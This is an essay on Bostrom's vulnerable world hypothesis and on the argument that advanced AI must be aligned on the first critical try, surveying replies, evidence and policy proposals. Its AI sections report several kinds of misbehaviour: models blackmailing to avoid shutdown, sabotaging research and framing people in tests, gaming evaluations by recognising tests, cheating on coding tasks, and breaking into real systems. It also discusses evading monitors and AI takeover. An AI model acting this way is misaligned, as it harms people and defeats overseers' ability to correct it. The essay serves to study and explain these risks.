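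He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. If civilization recovers, the knowledge of how to build the bomb is still there when people learn to make glass and generators again. The survivors learn what went wrong in both scenarios, but in the pessimistic one they cannot use the lesson because society has fallen apart.

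The thought experiment shows that civilization survived the discovery of fission partly because of a property of uranium that nobody chose. It doesn't show how likely another discovery is to be both destructive and easy to use. Evidence from biology is more relevant to that question. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published their results.

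### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why. "Easy nukes" is an example of Type-1, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction and a few of them want to. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. Even without cooperating, a few hundred of them could devastate civilization if each destroyed a city.

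A Type-1 danger depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ in a year that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Punishment comes too late in either case. After the first bombings, people would at least be warned and could try to prevent the rest, but the germ might kill billions without any warning.

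Type-2a vulnerabilities come from powerful actors, usually states, that have strong incentives to do something terrible. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then have survived almost unharmed, and each would have known that the other was making the same calculation. A government might have attacked simply because it feared that waiting would be fatal. The real balance may have been less secure than people thought, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a time when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines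 were.

Correction fails in the "safe first strike" case even though everyone understands the danger. Cold War governments knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet by 1986 they had built some 70,000 warheads, which Bostrom estimates cost well over ten trillion dollars. No government could fix the mistake by disarming alone. After a war, the defeated side could learn nothing, and the war's effects on the climate might ruin the victor too.

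In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slightly harmful things for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Greenhouse gases might build up for decades with little visible harm before temperatures shot up. By the time people had the evidence, they would already have released most of the gas. Leaded petrol followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. But correction can work in such cases, because the damage takes time to build up and governments can hold polluters to account afterwards. Bostrom notes that governments did act against chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, through the Montreal Protocol.

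With a Type-0 vulnerability, responsible people can cause a disaster without malice or rivalry, by going ahead with a new technology whose benefits they wrongly judge to outweigh its harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" until it has consumed the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Their analysis could contain a hidden mistake, as the calculations for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test did, and if that mistake led to the disaster, nobody would be left to correct it.

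Bostrom is careful about what he counts as Type-0. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have wanted to wait but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Bostrom classes this case as at least partly Type-2a, because competition would have driven the decision. The case is also difficult for Jonas's rule, since both testing the bomb and leaving it to Hitler could look like gambling with humanity's existence or essence.

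The typology shows that error correction can fail for reasons that have little to do with how fast people learn. A physicist who destroys the world by accident has made a mistake and would have wanted someone to point it out. A terrorist who releases a plague on purpose has not made that kind of mistake, and a commander who strikes first may have reasoned correctly from a terrible position. In those two cases, the error belongs to the society that let the weapon spread or failed to agree on controls, and that society may have no person or body with the power to correct it.

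### Four ways to stabilize the world

The hypothesis is only about what will happen if development continues under present conditions, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom considers four ways to change those conditions: restrict technological development, change people's motives, greatly improve preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two have only limited promise.

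Stopping technological development altogether would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour giving up some particularly dangerous lines of research, such as new laser methods for enriching uranium. He also wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, relative to dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if each month without a defence carried a serious risk. But delay cannot solve the problem if the means of destruction stay ahead of the means of defence for a very long time.

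Changing motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To see why, let N be the number of people who would misuse a new technology, and T the number it would take to devastate civilization. Halving N prevents devastation only if T lies between N/2 and N. Nobody knows T, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that one person might be enough, or ten, or a thousand. If the values of T below N span k powers of ten, halving N removes a share of the risk equal to

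log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.3 / k

which is 10 per cent when k is three and 5 per cent when k is six.

Motives matter more when only a few governments have the dangerous capability than when everyone has it. A first strike would be a much smaller worry if the rival governments got on as well as Finland and Sweden. But suppose everyone could save a small fraction of their income by doing something that would devastate civilization if half the world did it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, they would still do it whenever the saving was larger than that.

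### Surveillance and world government

This leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station looks at the video and may question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and software monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could be used.

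If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he says, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That would have been nearly $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. He thinks the system might even save money at that price by preventing ordinary crime, but he does not claim that anyone could build it for that price yet.

Surveillance inside countries does little to prevent a "safe first strike", because the danger comes from states themselves. Bostrom concedes that it might make matters worse, since strong control over their own populations helped modern states fight their bloodiest wars. For that kind of danger, he looks to a global institution that could order states to dismantle their weapons, and then inspect them or keep an arsenal of its own. Some dangers would need both remedies. If a single germ could kill billions,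 every country would have to watch its laboratories and citizens, and one that refused on grounds of privacy would put everyone else at risk. For the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, so the institution would not need to be democratic.

Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear could leave too little time to respond. International agreements often take decades, and building a reliable surveillance system would take many years, but there might be only days or hours of warning, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published biology result into a weapon. A society that waited would be relying on the reactive approach he had rejected in 2002. He suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this would create a risk of totalitarianism.

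Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of mass surveillance and global government, which people have to weigh against other reasons. He does not say that the world should adopt these measures, all things considered, and he says almost nothing about the arguments against them because he thinks those arguments are already well known. In practice he suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

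### Replies to the hypothesis

Some of the published replies concern definitions. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks the premise that "technological development continues" is ambiguous. If researchers deliberately avoided the dangerous branches, development could continue without the predicted devastation. He also objects that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what people do with a technology once it exists. He would rather map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Bostrom's differential technological development already goes some way in this direction. The two disagree about how much people can know in advance, but Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

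The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) sets a different threshold in *Existential Security*, which covers threats that come from human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Bostrom would count a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, but Sears would include it only if it brought down civilization. Sears's threshold is closer to the idea of an irrecoverable error, though people might rebuild after a collapse too.

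Sears also asks whose security a policy against these dangers should protect. He argues that governments could make existential threats worse by treating them as matters of national security, so he wants policy to protect humankind as a whole instead. The nuclear arms race is an example, since each side built more weapons to make itself safer. His argument counts against leaving one dominant superpower in charge of preventing these threats, because it would probably put its own security first and might provoke the war it was supposed to prevent.

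Putting humankind first does not settle who would act on its behalf. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with the first attempt in the study of existential risk to define security explicitly and build a policy framework on that definition. In their subtitle, they ask whether such a project means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Humanity has no government or army, so particular people would have to use the new powers in its name, and they might disagree with everyone else about what humanity needs.

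Ćirković has a related worry that a surveillance state could create more of the people it was built to catch. Bostrom says little about how people come to join the apocalyptic residual, and Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes many of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A character in a novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even doubling the residual might raise the risk only modestly. The effect would matter more under near-total surveillance, because the system would depend on catching almost everyone in the residual.

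The low threshold for devastation creates a further problem for the remedies. Bostrom chose it because people might accept drastic measures to prevent a disaster well short of extinction. But he also warns that if the wrong group captured a world government, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Such a lock-in might be an existential catastrophe, whereas the disaster the world government was meant to prevent might have left most people alive and free to learn from it. By Price's rule, even a small chance of a permanent regime deserves serious attention. The case for the remedies is therefore stronger if the existential-risk version of the hypothesis is true, because then the disaster, like the remedies, could cause irreversible losses.

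## The argument that advanced AI must be got right on the first critical try

Most of the people in Bostrom's examples misuse a technology or make mistakes with it. An advanced AI system might act on aims of its own, and some researchers think people will have only one chance to get those aims right. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want from it. The first critical try is the first time a failure of alignment would kill everyone. Wildavsky's method of improving first models by fixing the faults that appear in use fails if the first serious fault kills everyone, because nobody is left to learn from it.

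### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He and the institute's president, Nate Soares, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to it. It has four premises:

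1. At some point developers will build an AI system, or a group of systems, that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned and tries, nobody will be in a position to work out what went wrong and build a better one.
3. So developers have to align it using what they learned from weaker systems, whose failures people can survive.
4. Those lessons may not carry over, because the dangerous system will have abilities and options that no earlier system had.

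An alignment method therefore gets its first real test when failure is already fatal. Yudkowsky thinks present methods would almost certainly fail that test.

He thinks the problem can be solved. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, he expects they would learn within a century which ideas worked. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in six months. His standard of success is also low. He would accept a system that could do some enormously powerful piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

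Yudkowsky argues that developers also face a deadline. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. An agreement among the largest developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. In Bostrom's terms, such an AI would be a black ball that more and more people could draw. Yudkowsky says that either the deadline or the single try would make alignment a terrible challenge on its own.

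The fourth premise needs the most defence. Developers train a system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it. They cannot do this with fatal actions, so they train it in safe conditions and have to hope that the training holds in dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear until a system is fairly capable. Only then, for instance, can it work out that looking well behaved would serve its aims. Yudkowsky supposes that about half of the problems of superintelligence appear only after this one. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it realistically and find a remedy that also worked on the real problem.

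Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour served that end well enough. Then they invented contraception during a burst of technological change that was very fast by evolutionary standards. An observer of early humans would have had little warning of the change. But human evolution is a single case, and unlike natural selection, a developer who sees trouble coming can change the training.

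Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the premise with a co-worker, Bob, who is being considered for dictator of a country. He could first be tested as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

In their other illustration, which comes from physics, aliens offer the Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's mechanics want to go ahead, because they have many successful predictions and only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The delivery would fail, because Newton's mechanics breaks down at speeds close to that of light. The example shows that a theory can pass thousands of tests and still fail outside their range. Yet engineers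 used the same mechanics to send astronauts to the Moon, where nobody had been before. A theory fails in a new environment only if that environment differs in some respect that the theory gets wrong. To complete the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that dangerous AI differs from safe AI in such a respect. Their example of Bob is meant to supply that reason, which is that a system that could really take power faces a choice no tested system has faced.

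### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that almost any action can be a critical try. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could die if it contained poison, and would learn nothing from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely, and an irrecoverable mistake is alarming only if it is reasonably likely.

Carlsmith adds that an outcome can be uncertain even when skill has no effect on it. A scientist might see a 10 per cent chance that an experiment will set off a supervolcano, when in fact no version of the experiment could disturb it. Similarly, ordinary training might turn out not to make AI systems deceptive, in which case developers would not need a special technique to prevent deception. Going ahead without knowing this would still have been a terrible gamble.

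To say when a failure of alignment would be fatal, Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries. Until an AI has it, people are safe because the AI could not take over. Afterwards they are safe only if it does not choose to. He distinguishes four types:

- With a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
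- With a coordination advantage, a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
- With a short-term correlation advantage, humans would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without any plan between them.
- With a long-term correlation advantage, the same would happen if the agents' separate bids for power were spread over a long period.

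Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid a unilateral advantage altogether, and should try. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong and well defended enough that no single agent could win. That would be difficult if one system could improve or copy itself very quickly, or began far ahead of the others.

A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AI agents to restrain others. They may need AI to defend networks against AI hackers, or to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. The agents that keep any one of them from taking over could then take over as a group. People could lower this risk by relying more on simple tools whose properties they can verify, and by limiting the agents' ability to coordinate. Carlsmith expects such limits to help with systems only somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that they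 would work for much stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different aims to cooperate and leave humanity out. He and Soares also say that a scheme for making AIs police one another would itself have to work the first time.

Carlsmith thinks a short-term correlation advantage is the hardest to avoid, because limiting coordination between agents does not prevent it. A war, a natural disaster or seeing another agent try might give many agents a reason to seek power at once. A long-term correlation advantage is easier to prevent, because people who have six months between two incidents can deal with the first before the second begins. This is ordinary error correction, which works as long as failures come slowly enough.

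Developers may not know which try is the critical one, because the probability that an AI's takeover attempt would succeed may rise gradually from one system to the next, with no clear moment when the advantage becomes decisive. Getting the first critical try right is also not enough, because developers may later build something more powerful.

### Rehearsals

People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. NASA rehearsed nearly everything in safer but similar conditions. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about fifteen kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back, and Apollo 11 landed two months later. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about a first critical try comes from the belief that AI developers cannot rehearse like this.

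An AI system may behave differently in a rehearsal because it recognizes the rehearsal or because it has no real power to misuse, whereas the lunar surface was the same whether or not a crew meant to land on it. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI's behaviour before the critical point predicts how it or its successors will behave afterwards. Carlsmith keeps this question separate from the claim that the first critical try has to succeed. Someone can accept that failure would be final and still think that developers can learn enough beforehand.

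### Evidence on whether the lessons carry over

Nobody can run the decisive experiment and report the result, but researchers can test smaller jumps, such as whether training in one kind of situation changes a model's behaviour in another. Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers have unusual access to those models, but also a stake in how they turn out.

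In fictional scenarios, models from several companies have sometimes done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about ten thousand examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

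The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although the AI itself had to act in the tests, a small set of these conversations worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

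A lesson about giving advice carried over to action, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the fourth premise. In the same study, an earlier production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate close to zero after Anthropic trained it on imitations of the tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

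A different team found that Sonnet 4.5's good scores were misleading in another way. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model's measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests and then choosing the most ethical action. When researchers who study models' inner workings partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. One would expect this from the story of Bob. But the researchers caught the error and had the tools to measure it.

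Other studies offer evidence on both sides. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure these faults, and Yudkowsky is worried about faults that nobody has seen. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Developers can use this effect to steer what a model learns,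 but it also means that good training examples are not enough to guarantee that a model learns the intended values.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a gloomier summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also described a problem with noticing errors. Developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will see less of what their systems are doing as the systems become more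 dangerous.

Both Anthropic accounts can be right, since one reports that some kinds of training carry over well and the other that many do not. A mixed record is tolerable for ordinary products, because a company can release a model, find the gaps and fix them. Before a critical try, developers would need to know which kinds of training will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their best methods work and have no systematic evidence about how those methods fare as models become more capable.

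Real accidents have also shown that tests can fail to be isolated from the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious. People noticed the error, told those affected and investigated, which could encourage a developer. They were able to do this because the models could not disable the people investigating them.

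In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

### Many tries before the last one

The phrase "first try" may be misleading, because developers will have aligned hundreds of weaker systems by then. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems, but he replies that aligning systems that cannot kill anyone may be a different task from aligning systems that can.

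*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a forum post, argues that researchers can make all their failed attempts on paper. Engineers rely on sound blueprints instead of building the same bridge a hundred times to make sure it is safe, and physicists worked out that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before anyone exploded one. On this view, the main danger is that somebody builds the AI before the blueprint is ready. A commenter replied that many space probes failed after years of work by brilliant people with millions of dollars to spend. The probes are the fairer comparison for now. Bridge builders rely on a theory of loads and materials that has worked for centuries, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more capable.

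Other critics deny that there will be a sharp threshold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest that AI development works this way, and that the book dwells on failed reactors and spacecraft while leaving out those that worked. If systems improve gradually and companies release each one, people will encounter the problems one at a time, while they are still small.

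A commenter on *A non-review* replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap between conditions in which people can observe their failures and learn from them and conditions in which "failure kills the observer". However smooth the transition, developers must still generalize from the first to the second. This is correct, but the speed of the transition still matters. If the last safe system is almost as capable as the first dangerous one, its behaviour should be a better guide to the dangerous system's than that of a much weaker system.

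Gradual progress might also produce a warning. If a misaligned system tries to take over when its chance of success is 10 per cent, people will survive the attempt nine times out of ten and learn from it. If it waits until its chance is 95 per cent, they will survive only one time in twenty. How much people learn from a slow transition therefore depends partly on how long misaligned systems would wait, which nobody knows. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: what will happen before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

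### Catching and fixing misalignment

Some developers plan to rely on trial and error and make more of the errors survivable. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, describes one such plan. Developers would train a model and then audit it with many largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings and testing it under pressure. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep watching after release and return to training if they saw new signs. The plan assumes that at least one known method would expose a seriously misaligned system before it did irrecoverable harm, but not that anyone will understand alignment deeply. Anthropic had already used the approach on a small scale. Tests of unfinished versions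 of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on programming tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed this.

The essay is candid about a weakness. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may end up with one that is good at passing. How serious this is depends on how often training goes wrong. Let m be the share of attempts that produce a misaligned model, and q the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

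mq / (mq + 1 − m)

Suppose the tests catch 95 per cent of misaligned models, so that q is 0.05. If one attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten do, the chance is 31 per cent. Passing the tests is much less reassuring in the second case, and developers may not know which case they are in. Retraining can also raise q if it removes the signs of a fault without removing the fault. According to the essay, excellent tests might survive thousands of rounds of retraining, while a set of only two or three tests might fail after a handful.

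Yudkowsky also objects that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds that even perfect detection would not solve the problem, since people may learn that a moderately capable system is planning to kill them and still not know how to build a more capable one that isn't.

*Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan for AI at about the level of human experts, and expects its main assumptions to start failing once systems become much better than people at reasoning. The hope is that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defends a similar hope in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of human ability, and notes that Claude was already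 writing almost all of his team's research code by the end of 2025. Automated researchers would get far more research done in the time available, but people still could not repeat a fatal experiment. They would also have to trust these researchers before solving the problem the researchers were working on.

### Proposals to slow down or limit each step

In 2026 the heads of leading laboratories began to call for smaller or slower steps. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of the most advanced development.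 Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would slow the kind of rapid self-improvement that, in Carlsmith's view, could make a unilateral advantage hard to prevent, and would give people time to find a model's faults before it passed them on to a more capable successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These first steps may have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

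Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because care and competence are enough only if lessons from today's models carry over to more advanced ones; otherwise, a careful laboratory could do everything right by its own tests and still fail.

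According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would make each jump beyond tested conditions smaller, whereas Amodei's waiting period would give people longer to study a system between jumps. Under either proposal, developers could discover more of their mistakes on systems they can still switch off.

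OpenAI suggests basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A safety limit would have to reflect how close a system is to being able to disempower people, and two models that predict text equally well might differ greatly in this respect. Developers who relied on the wrong measure could pass the critical point while still measuring below the limit.

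## Whether discovery is like drawing balls from an urn

The proposals to slow down AI assume that developers can learn something about the next system before they build it. In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, people learn nothing about a ball until they have drawn it. His critics object that real invention doesn't work like this, and Bostrom partly agrees. They disagree about whether the differences between invention and the urn make discovery safer.

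### What the plain urn assumes

Taken literally, the urn implies four things about invention:

- Every ball has its colour from the start. A technology is harmless or deadly whatever else people know and however they govern themselves.
- People draw blind. Nobody can tell what colour a ball is before taking it out.
- One draw does not affect another. Taking out a white ball leaves the other balls as they were.
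- Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

If such an urn holds 1,000 balls and one is black, the first draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. After 500 safe draws, 500 balls remain, so the next draw has a 1 in 500 chance. Anyone who empties the urn is certain to draw the black ball, and nothing they learn along the way helps them avoid it. Bostrom writes that if research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out".

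Bostrom's own definitions weaken the first assumption. A black ball destroys civilization by default, meaning under present standards of policing and global governance. The same technology might be only grey in a society that could stop people from misusing it. The fourth assumption is more realistic. Even if a ruined society forgot how to make a weapon, he expects that its descendants would rediscover the method once they took up physics again. But a good enough defence against the weapon would have much the same effect as putting the ball back.

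### Clues, strings and the order of discovery

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This is useless in the plain urn model, because people who can't tell the balls apart can change how fast they draw but can't choose which ball they get.

Bostrom recognises the problem and changes the urn metaphor in three ways. First, he gives the balls different textures that correlate with their colours, so people get a clue before they draw. For example, a researcher who sets out to make a virus more contagious has some idea of what success would mean. Second, Bostrom ties some of the balls together with strings or elastic bands, so pulling out one drags others along. Cheap machines for making DNA to order, for instance, would help both people who design vaccines and people who design weapons. Third, he makes the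 urn long and narrow because some technologies have to come before others, so a society is unlikely to have both jet planes and flint axes.

With these changes the advice makes sense. Textures give people a reason to prefer one ball to another, strings show them what else they may be pulling out, and the narrow shape sometimes lets them reach a defence before the weapon it protects against. The order matters even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because a society that already has the defence can survive the weapon. Delaying the worst inventions may also help if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous ones.

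Scientists sometimes reply that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work didn't change when a discovery arrived would be wasting time and money. Anyone whose research is worth funding must make some discoveries happen sooner, so it matters which discoveries those are.

How much the policy can achieve depends on how reliable the textures are, and the record is mixed. Leo Szilard understood the physics well enough to see in 1933 what a nuclear chain reaction might lead to. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, misread the same clue and said during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. The Australians who made the deadly mousepox virus had been looking for a contraceptive, so their aim gave little warning of the result.

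People also need a reason to follow the policy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that Bostrom appeals to altruistic researchers and funders, while most technology comes from markets, which supply too little safety. Nielsen would like to change the incentives, perhaps with new financial instruments or a tax on technologies that harm people other than the buyer and seller. He suggests that governments might consider an "AI danger tax", but admits that future harms are harder to tax than present ones. For an irrecoverable error, the government would have to tax the risk before any harm occurred, because nobody would be left to pay afterwards.

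### Why many hands raise the risk

Bostrom's last change to the urn metaphor makes it more worrying. He replaces the single careful hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching in for gold, glory and citations. Most of them may leave a ball alone if it feels dangerous, but any one of them can pull it out.

This can happen even if everybody means well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show with a simple model. Each of N people can take some action that will affect everyone, such as publishing a discovery. The action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each will act if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, nobody should act, but the chance that at least one person does is

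1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that a person's error is below x. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would make the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people the chance is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is about 97 per cent. The group's average estimate could be excellent and it would make no difference, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

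Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Their clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but there were hardly any wild ones until 1859, when Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England to hunt. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied until they were destroying large areas of farmland.

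As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to the group, or demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad and estimates typically err by about 1, two people should each act only if they estimate its value above 0.54, and four people should each act only if their estimate is above 1.

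The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four think wise. The more governments that have to agree to a safeguard against a dangerous technology, the more likely one of them will wrongly judge the safeguard harmful and block it.

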